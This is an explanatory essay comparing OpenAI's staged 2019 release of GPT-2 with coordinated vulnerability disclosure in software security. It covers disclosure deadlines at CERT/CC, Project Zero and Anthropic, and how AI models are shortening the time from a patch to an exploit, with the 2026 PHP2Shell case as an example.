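# GPT-2, software vulnerability disclosure, and whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders

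## What OpenAI withheld in 2019, and why it spoke of responsible disclosure

GPT-2 is a computer program that writes text. OpenAI, an AI laboratory, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. AI researchers at the time usually published their models along with their papers. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term it took from computer security.

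In computer security, a vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. Under responsible disclosure, people who find a vulnerability tell the software's maker first, allow time for a patch, and then publish. The newer name for this practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a patch.

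OpenAI's choice of words raises two questions. The first is whether the comparison to software vulnerabilities was apt, since a language model is not a flaw in somebody's product and it is not at all clear who would patch what. The second is whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. For a given piece of knowledge, this is called its offense-defense balance.

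### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained only to guess the next word of a passage from all the words before it. Running the model repeatedly, and adding each guess to the passage, produces sentences and then paragraphs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the guesses improve. The finished model consists of these weights, and the full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, modify it or train it further without asking OpenAI. The argument over GPT-2 was therefore mostly about whether to release the weights.

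OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes a training set of 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, OpenAI used only those whose links on the discussion site Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data.

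GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in the same style, and its best output stayed coherent for a page or more. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

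GPT-2 also did well on tests for which it had received no specific training. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which checks whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 percent, against a previous record of 63.7 percent (people score above 92). It remained far behind specialized systems in translation and summarization, but it had picked up some ability at both from next-word prediction alone. Staff had compared versions of different sizes and seen ability jump with each increase. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement and was then OpenAI's policy director, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that because of this they were already thinking about the successors that anyone could build by making the model bigger.

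### What OpenAI published, what it kept back, and its reasons

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it released the smallest, together with a technical paper and the sampling code, which generates text from a trained model. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training dataset and the training code.

The announcement named four malicious uses. People might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick the recipient into handing over passwords or money). People can do all of these without a language model, but OpenAI was concerned about cost and volume, which it described as doing them "at scale". The concern was more concrete in a demonstration where GPT-2, after further training on Amazon reviews (called fine-tuning), could write product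 reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. The same post listed uses OpenAI welcomed, including writing assistants and better speech recognition.

Clark later thought that the list had named the right misuses but on too little evidence. OpenAI and its partners did compare how readers judged synthetic and real news articles, but no experiment supported the claim about impersonation. The list was an informed guess in February 2019, and OpenAI was fairly open about this in its post. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called both the decision and its public discussion of it an experiment.

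OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It argued that withholding the weights would limit how many organizations could do so at first, and would give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. In its post, OpenAI compared the situation with biotechnology and cybersecurity, fields that had long debated how to publish work with clear potential for misuse. It hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study for a similar debate in AI.

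The comparison is looser than the term "responsible disclosure" suggests. A security researcher who follows that procedure has a software maker to notify and normally a publication date. In its post, OpenAI named nobody who would use the delay to fix something and gave no date for releasing the rest of the model, though it promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. Objections came quickly, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told researchers to stop using the analogy to justify withholding their work.

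The danger of GPT-2 itself was only part of OpenAI's stated reasoning. OpenAI's stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most of what people can do, and it expected much harder publication decisions along the way. Clark explained in August 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that, where none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence" (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

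### Nine months of releases

OpenAI released the larger versions over the rest of the year. Older articles give different sizes for the same models because OpenAI's first parameter counts were wrong, as the company later noted alongside the published code.

| Month (2019) | Size first stated | Corrected size | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, sampling code |
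| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a baseline method for detecting GPT-2 text |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A trained detector, an updated report |

OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to its original post. It defined the term as releasing a family of models gradually and assessing the effects after each stage. It judged the May model riskier than the February one but much less risky than the full version, and believed many others could already train a similar model.

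Also in May, OpenAI began to share the two largest versions privately with outside researchers. By August it had four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon studied biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, summarizes the contract. Partners could use the model for internal research only and could not pass it on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication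 only on safety grounds.

The November version of that report describes staged release as what OpenAI did "instead of releasing the full 1.5 billion model in February", but the February post mentions no stages, and MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Some staff may have had stages in mind from the start, but no outsider could have planned around them.

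OpenAI's purpose for the delay also became more definite during the year. In February it wanted time for discussion. By November, Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine months had given researchers time to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to become a little less trusting of written text. OpenAI had by then reported no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding the last version would have protected little, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a complete "test case" to study.

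People who were there still disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's caution. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later attributed the handling of GPT-2 to the company's earlier belief that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump, and that the way to prepare was to treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy work at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. The documents from 2019 partly support both accounts. Clark's remark about generating evidence fits the idea that the release was a rehearsal for more powerful systems. But the February post also gives specific reasons for worrying about GPT-2 itself, and the releases that followed look much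 like the gradual approach that OpenAI now contrasts with its handling of GPT-2.

### Where the comparison came from

A year before GPT-2, a group of 26 authors from universities, companies and non-profits published a long report on how criminals, states and others might abuse AI. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Three of its authors, Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, also signed the GPT-2 announcement. The day after that announcement, Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the report's lead author now worked at OpenAI and had been closely involved in the decision about GPT-2's release.

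Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made four main recommendations in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. One was to find good practices in fields with more experience of dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for harm as well as good, and to apply them to AI where they fit. Their leading example was computer security. They were surest about red teaming, in which an organization has experts attack its own systems to find weak points. On disclosure, they mostly asked questions, which concerned two rather different situations.

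The first was a flaw in an AI system. Researchers had shown, for instance, that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a recognition program misclassify it. Brundage and colleagues asked whether the field should have a confidential way to report such flaws to the people who built or used the system, much like the vulnerability disclosure that already existed for ordinary software.

The other was an AI system that is useful to attackers because it works as intended. The report's example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which could be used for fraud and disinformation. For such systems, the report raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication, and it cited as precedent the computer security practice of keeping exploits private until developers have had a chance to fix the flaw. GPT-2 belongs in this category, because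 OpenAI had found no defect to report and was worried by how well the model wrote.

Much of what OpenAI later did appears in the report as a possibility. Brundage and colleagues described openness as a range, from a vague description of a result to the full code with a trained model and tutorials, and observed that the less a laboratory shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the work. OpenAI's release of a paper and a small model falls somewhere in the middle of that range. They also suggested sharing sensitive results with a limited set of trusted organizations, much as OpenAI did with its four partners. They added that anyone who borrows a practice such as responsible disclosure should state the reasons publicly, so that others can judge them, and should not use fear of misuse as cover for commercial secrecy.

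The analogy also had some appeal outside OpenAI. Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, set out to argue for releasing it but could not decide whether OpenAI should. He saw value in a few months' warning before the technology spread. He compared a release without warning to a zero-day, and was reluctant to have AI researchers treat such releases as normal.

The 2018 report had been less certain how far responsible disclosure would carry over to AI. Even for flaws in AI systems, it did not settle whom to notify, how much notice to give, or what the equivalent of a patch would be. It also expected that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from attack, and most of the misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 was manipulation.

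## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works, and when it protects users

Brundage and colleagues left questions about notice and patches open for AI. Ordinary software has fairly settled answers to them, but those answers are based on the assumption that attackers need weeks or months to find a flaw themselves or work it out from a patch. By November 2026, AI had shortened that time so much that Google and Anthropic, an AI company, both rewrote their disclosure rules.

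### From a private report to an installed fix

Security researchers call the maker of a piece of software its vendor. The people who look after an open-source project, whose code anyone can read, are its maintainers. Sometimes a coordinator acts as a go-between. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group in the United States that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly deciding what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

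A typical case goes like this:

1. A finder discovers a flaw. Finders include academics, customers, security companies and other software makers.
2. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough technical detail for the vendor to reproduce it. Many vendors have an email address or a private bug tracker for this.
3. The vendor checks whether the report is accurate and judges how serious the flaw is.
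4. The vendor writes a patch and tests it. Finders often help, partly because a first patch can miss some of the problem or introduce a new flaw.
5. Until the patch is out, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. This period is the embargo. Vendors sometimes let in other companies, such as distributors that package the software for their own customers, so that they can all release the fix together.
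6. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice listing the affected versions and how to update them.
7. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks later.
8. Users install the patch.

Users are safe only after the last step, installing the fix, which can come long after the others. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described a delay that users never see. After a chip maker fixes its driver, for example, phone makers still have to build the fix into their own software before anyone can install it. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announced the affected vendor and product but gave no technical details. The aim was to let companies that use the product know that a fix was coming.

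If the vendor does not respond, the finder can give notice and then publish, or ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC first tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case, then contacts the vendor. The countdown to publication starts at its first attempt to make contact, so a vendor gains no time by staying silent, although CERT/CC will negotiate the date with vendors that reply.

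A vendor may also say it will not fix the flaw. Project Zero (2019) then publishes the details along with its own assessment of the vendor's response, reasoning that if the vendor does not consider the bug a security problem, there is no reason to keep it secret.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions. Many vendors wanted flaws kept secret until they had a patch, since publication also informs attackers. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish at once, so that users could protect themselves and vendors would be shamed into acting. In CERT/CC's experience, flaws did not stay secret anyway. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people who discover flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act.

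In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers discussed flaws openly (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would still not publish exploits, as Government Technology reported at the time. The current policy keeps the 45-day period, but CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

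For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, so Google's Project Zero gave vendors a 90-day deadline. From 2021, if the patch came in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing so that users could install it. A vendor that had nearly finished a patch could get 14 more days. Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older arrangement without deadlines, but most policies now also use the term for procedures with a deadline.

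Vendors mostly met the deadline. By July 2025 Project Zero had applied it to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. One vendor responded 40 percent faster over a seven-year period, and another released security updates twice as often. The team had no comparison group and had heard that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's, so some of the improvement may have come at the expense of other fixes. The results still look much better than what Google's researchers had seen without a deadline. Ashish Arora and colleagues also favored a deadline, based on a mathematical model.

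Google's Project Zero argued that publishing an unpatched flaw made little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually covered only one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skilled labor. Anyone who could do that could probably find other flaws without Google's help. The argument was reasonable when skilled labor was scarce, but it is weaker now that AI can do much of the work.

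### One flaw under several deadlines

CERT/CC and Anthropic both use a 45-day period, but CERT/CC counts it from the report and Anthropic from the patch. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws, has given maintainers 90 days from the report and has then waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

Anthropic will soon shorten both of its periods. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026), maintainers will have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. The wait after a patch will be 30 days. Project Zero has dropped that wait. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced on 13 November that the team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw has been patched. That period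 will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

A case from 2026 gives an idea of what these rules mean in practice. PHP is a programming language that many websites run on. On 11 August the security firm Calif privately reported a critical flaw in it, one of a pair that researchers named PHP2Shell. PHP's maintainers released the patches on 21 October, 71 days later, according to the disclosure specialist Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. The policies below did not govern this case, but if they had, the finder would have published on these dates:

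| Policy | Publication date | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC: 45 days from the report | 25 September | 26 days before |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026: 30 days after a patch that meets the 90-day deadline | 20 November | 30 days after |
| Silvanovich, current rule: 90 days from the report | 9 November | 19 days after |
| Silvanovich, from February 2027: 60 days | 10 October | 11 days before |
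| Silvanovich, from January 2028: 30 days | 10 September | 41 days before |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026: full details 45 days after a patch that meets the 90-day deadline | 5 December | 45 days after |
| Anthropic, from January 2027: 30 days for a critical flaw | 10 September | 41 days before |

A vendor facing an earlier deadline would presumably work faster. Some exceptions are also possible, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress. But the new rules will protect users only if vendors speed up. If PHP's maintainers still needed 71 days in 2028, Project Zero would publish a flaw like this one almost six weeks before users could fix it.

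Attacks already in progress call for a much shorter period. Google and Anthropic both aim for seven days in that case.

### Flaws that others already know or soon find

An embargo helps users only if it gives defenders a head start. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions for this:

- Attackers do not already know the flaw.
- The vendor releases a patch before attackers discover the flaw independently.
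- Attackers need longer to turn the published patch into an exploit than users need to install it.

Attackers keep quiet about the flaws they know, so it is hard to measure how often they already know one that a researcher reports. One indirect measure is the time to exploit, the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack. Google's threat researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The latest estimate, in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), is minus seven days, meaning that on average the first known attack came a week before the patch. The report draws on investigations that Google's security firm Mandiant carried out in 2025.

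That average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used for months before anyone noticed could pull it below zero. So it is not evidence that attackers already know about the typical flaw that has been reported to a vendor but not yet fixed. The change also began before AI could have caused much of it. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from ordinary human and organizational failures.

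Researchers have better evidence on how often two people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 6 percent of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), studied public bug records and found that 15 to 20 percent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Neither estimate counts flaws that attackers found and kept secret. Still, at either rate, most flaws would have stayed private through a 90-day embargo.

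An embargo is safer when nobody else is likely to find the flaw, but then it may not be worth looking for such flaws at all. Announcing one may do more harm than leaving it alone, because some users will be slow to patch. Eric Rescorla raised this doubt in 2005. According to Landolt and colleagues, he found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities made software substantially better. His doubt is much weaker when rediscovery is common, since attackers will then find the flaw anyway, but embargoes are also less reliable in that case.

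Rediscovery seems to have become more common. Anthropic reports, without giving a figure, that the rate is rising as models improve, because different models can increasingly find the same bugs. Silvanovich describes the same risk and adds that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Comparing this rate with Project Zero's is not entirely fair, because many of Anthropic's reports were recent and it sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. But outside security firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, which suggests most of the backlog is real.

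### From a published patch to an attack

A patch shows what the vendor changed, and a skilled reader can often use it to work out what was wrong. Project Zero warned years ago that attackers study patches for this reason, and that publishing a fix in source code usually amounts to publishing the flaw. The time this work took protected users. Silvanovich now treats that time as roughly zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model of what attackers do. This is why Project Zero no longer waits 30 days after a patch before explaining the flaw. If attackers can understand the patch almost at once, withholding the explanation mainly gives users a false sense of secrecy.

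In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues gave an AI agent built on GPT-4 a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87 percent of them when it had the public description of each flaw, and 7 percent when it did not. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites this result along with more recent attacks. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for programmers, nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. The first attempt on a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came 20 hours after the advisory.

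Madhavapeddy had just had a similar experience. He helps maintain cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to handle web traffic. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that someone had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable model. He wrote a fix and posted it publicly for review, expecting a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two. About ten minutes later, someone was probing his website for this kind of flaw. He released the patched version on 22 August.

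He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories. The timing on one website is weak evidence for this, since scanners constantly check public sites for common flaws. His other observation is harder to dismiss. Knowing only roughly what the flaw was, he had asked an AI agent to examine the code. Claude Fable refused because he lacked access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected defenders. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, examined it and found several related problems, and his agent produced a working exploit against a test server in under a minute.

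Installing a patch still takes people days or weeks. They have to hear about it, often wait for a distributor to package it, check that it does not break anything, and restart their systems. So at this stage, attackers have saved far more time than users.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

The PHP case combined several of these problems. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, had enrolled PHP in an OpenAI program that pays for security audits of open-source software, and the firm Calif carried out the audit. According to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Calif soon asked the foundation's security engineer for an urgent meeting because it already had a working exploit. The flaws could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server.

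The security company Wiz sent in its own report on 24 August, 13 days after Calif's, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 18 September. The PHP Foundation had found one of the flaws in 2024 but went months without agreeing on a fix, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Delays like this led Google to set deadlines.

Moussouris describes how the embargo then broke down. On 20 October the flaws' numbers in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, leaked. PHP announced that patches were coming and brought the release forward by a day, while distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later Calif accidentally posted a video of its exploit. The next morning the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the patch under embargo, shipped it to its customers more than six hours before the agreed time.

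Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had acted because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit. Barnes (2026) also argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports of attacks did not hold up.

*PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies recorded exploitation attempts before the patches came out. Amazon recorded one four days before, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), which would put it three days before the leak. Someone outside the embargo may therefore have already known about the flaw, through an earlier leak or their own discovery. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) notes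 that it is uncertain whether the attempts worked on real systems, and that there is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

Lorenc, a defender, gave the clearest evidence of AI's effect. He said that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that his team used a leading AI model to find the same bugs that night. Before AI models could do this, such a remark would have been fairly harmless.

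### Whether an embargo is still worth having

Madhavapeddy thinks that conventional embargoes no longer provide extra time to fix flaws, at least in open-source projects, because an AI agent can find a flaw from a rough hint. PHP2Shell fits his view quite well. A large and popular project also has more finders, distributors and reviewers who must keep the flaw secret, and Project Zero had long declined to share its reports with third parties because sharing them made leaks more likely.

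Moussouris sees a more familiar problem, in which AI has added more finders to a process that was always difficult with many parties. She expects many more cases like PHP2Shell. In 2008 she helped the researcher Dan Kaminsky coordinate the repair of a serious flaw in the internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until people had patched, and the patches revealed little about the flaw. A security firm still published the details by accident 13 days after the patches came out. The timing of the PHP leak was considerably worse, since it happened the day before the patch.

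Project Zero, too, kept the embargo when it shortened its deadlines. Silvanovich accepts that the embargo's benefits are shrinking but believes some remain in the short term. Vendors had warned Project Zero that an abrupt change would give attackers unpatched flaws. They also feared that companies would put Google's reports ahead of more serious ones, or decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. This is why the reduction to 30 days will take more than a year.

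CERT/CC is more skeptical of short deadlines. It describes 45 days as already tough for a large organization and adds that "Making it shorter won't realistically help the problem." CERT/CC made that judgment when people wrote the patches, and Anthropic argues that models can now also help write them. Models cannot yet help much with testing a patch on every supported version or with equipment that is hard to update. Anthropic will still agree on a longer timetable with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards.

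So far Anthropic has found it hard to enforce its own deadline. In November 2026 it acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

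## The GPT-2 release compared with vulnerability disclosure, step by step

In 2019, OpenAI borrowed the idea of an embargo from software vulnerability disclosure for its release of GPT-2. Embargoes on software flaws were under much less strain then than they are now. The table compares the GPT-2 release with an ordinary case of coordinated disclosure.

| | Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | GPT-2, 2019 |
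|---|---|---|
| What the finder has | A flaw in someone else's product | A capability that OpenAI built itself |
| What stays secret at first | The flaw's existence and details | The larger models' weights, the training code and the dataset, but not the capability |
| Who hears first | The vendor or a coordinator | Selected journalists, then research partners from May |
| Who can fix it | The vendor or maintainers | No single party, though online platforms can filter some of the output |
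| What the fix is | A patch that removes the flaw | Imperfect detection and warier readers |
| How long the delay lasts | Usually 45 to 90 days from the report, and getting shorter | 264 days for the largest model |
| What ends the delay | A patch, a deadline or an attack in progress | OpenAI's own judgment after each stage |
| Whether the finder promises to publish | Normally yes | Not in February; a conditional plan in August |

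### What OpenAI kept secret, and who heard first

Under an embargo, a security researcher hides even the existence of a flaw. OpenAI, by contrast, told everyone what GPT-2 could do and described in a paper how it had built the model, but withheld the finished model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, tried to rebuild GPT-2 that spring. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, reports Leahy as saying that the code OpenAI had published was about 80 percent of what he needed, and that the secrecy had made the project more attractive.

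Howard thought that showing a problem can be solved is perhaps the most important step in developing a technology. If he was right, OpenAI had revealed much of what an embargo would normally protect. The part it still withheld was mainly the result of an expensive training run.

A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that staff expected other laboratories to start talking about systems like GPT-2 and wanted to frame the subject first. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related model and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. A security researcher who suspects that someone else is close to finding the same flaw can press the vendor to hurry, but OpenAI had no vendor to press.

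Reporters heard about GPT-2 first. According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed its material to selected journalists who agreed to hold their stories until a set time. Journalists also call this an embargo, but it only sets the time of publication. The AI researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. OpenAI's post thanks eleven people, several of them from outside the company, for comments on drafts, but commenting on a draft is very different from testing a model.

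In software vulnerability disclosure, the party told first can do something about the flaw. The reporters who heard about GPT-2 first could only pass on the news, some under headlines like "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The EFF published its critique later in February. It took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and it agreed that cheap, convincing machine-written text deserved a debate. But it criticized how OpenAI had handled the release, especially its use of the computer security term "responsible disclosure".

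The EFF pointed out that responsible disclosure is always meant to end in publication, but OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the full model. It concluded that OpenAI was using a security term to justify withholding research.

A release date alone would not have satisfied the EFF. It argued that OpenAI could not ask a vendor to fix the problem of believable fake news, because the vulnerability is in society itself. The public has to learn about the technology and find ways to detect its output or live with it. The EFF also argued that the risk would grow during any finite delay, because powerful institutions would build similar models while most people still understood little about them.

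The point about vendors is nearly right, but some companies could help with some of the misuses on OpenAI's list. An email provider can filter phishing messages, and an online shop can remove fake reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give Facebook as an example of a defender with money and its own AI researchers. But none of these companies could change GPT-2, and each could protect only its own service.

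The claim about delay goes too far. A few months can lower the risk if people use them to prepare, and the EFF itself wanted society to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which takes time. The timing of a release can also matter. The same senior member of OpenAI remembered people telling him in 2018 not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Waiting until after an election is a limited delay with an obvious benefit, even if the same danger returns at the next one.

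The EFF had a stronger argument about what would make the delay useful. OpenAI had published a list of risks without a detailed assessment, and outside researchers could not check the list or do much about countermeasures without the model. The delay therefore had the drawbacks of an embargo without much of the preparation that justifies one.

This is why the EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academic researchers access to the full model. That is a smaller demand than full publication, and closer to what OpenAI later did than the critique's tone suggests.

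The EFF also feared that private laboratories, which have commercial reasons to keep their work to themselves, would publish less if a respected laboratory made withholding research acceptable. Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. The EFF doubted that any organization could assess the effects of its own research objectively, and it wanted independent researchers to agree on a process before anyone made another decision like OpenAI's.

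### Howard's zero-day argument and his arithmetic

Howard wrote before the EFF did and saw more merit in the analogy. He thought a powerful text generator released without warning could catch people unprepared, much as a zero-day does. He and other language researchers had been warning about misuse for some time, but in his experience people seldom take such warnings seriously until they see the technology work. OpenAI had now shown them that it worked and, by withholding the model, had given them some time before another organization copied it, which he guessed would take at least a couple of months.

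Howard was using "zero-day" loosely, for a danger that arrives before anyone has had time to prepare. In the strict sense, a model that nobody can patch would remain a zero-day forever. The looser sense probably gives the best version of the analogy because it does not depend on a vendor, although somebody still has to use the extra time. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had helped to plan the release, said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution.

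How much time people would have depended on the cost of training a copy. Howard could not find a figure for computing power in OpenAI's paper or its post, so he estimated the cost from the previous model:

1. GPT had taken one month to train on eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI training.
2. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. It probably needed longer training too, but Howard assumed that OpenAI's algorithms had improved enough to cancel this out. That gives 80 GPUs for one month.
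3. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Ten of them would cost about $53,000, which he rounded to $50,000.
4. Trial and error might double the bill, to about $100,000.

Someone willing to wait longer could buy eight GPUs for $4,000 to $10,000 and a machine to put them in for about $10,000. Training would then take ten months and cost around $20,000, plus some extra for data collection and mistakes.

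The estimate proved fairly accurate. Shevlane later put the cost of renting the computing power at $25,000 to $50,000. Leahy valued the computing power he used at about $43,000, though Google gave it to him for free and his model turned out much weaker than GPT-2.

These numbers also made Howard doubt that withholding the model was wise. He worried most about a foreign power that already ran disinformation campaigns and wanted to expand them. A $100,000 bill would stop a small organization but not a government. The only practical defense he could see was to use the same kind of model to identify disinformation and push back against it, and he expected this to work best when many people took part, as they do in Wikipedia and open-source software. People who could not try the model would also have little idea of what it could and could not do. Howard therefore expected that releasing the model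 would bring misuse sooner, but that withholding it would mean fewer defenses.

Small defenders faced a lower barrier than the $100,000 figure suggests. Howard himself said that most organizations working on AI already had eight GPUs, and that Amazon gave startups up to $100,000 in credit. In practice, OpenAI shut out only the groups with no AI staff, and many of them would probably have struggled to build a defense even with the weights.

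For attackers without much skill or money, the delay lasted longer than the couple of months Howard had counted on. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. A government that trained its own could have had one earlier.

### What OpenAI changed from May 2019

OpenAI partly met the objection that outsiders had no access when it began sharing the larger models in May. But it still chose its four partners and had to approve their research. Shevlane notes that most researchers had to wait for the public releases. The EFF had asked for much more than this.

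Crootof (2019), a law professor who had commented on OpenAI's post, was more generous in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. One problem with closed publication is that it favors large research institutions over small ones, and Crootof thought that sharing with trusted partners reduced this problem.

OpenAI's partners also differed from the companies that share a software embargo, which have to ship the fix. The partners mostly measured the problem, and none of them ran an email service or a social network that GPT-2 might flood with text. In its May update, almost three months after the public learned about GPT-2, OpenAI invited organizations that language models might affect to get in touch through an online form. A security researcher would have contacted those organizations before telling anyone else.

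For researchers without a partnership, the dataset of model outputs was probably more useful. OpenAI published roughly 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings, covering all four model sizes. Researchers could therefore train and test a detector on text from the full model without having the model itself. This partly answers Howard's worry about small defenders. However, OpenAI reported in August that detectors were less accurate when the generator had been fine-tuned, and a fixed set of samples does not cover everything a modified model might write.

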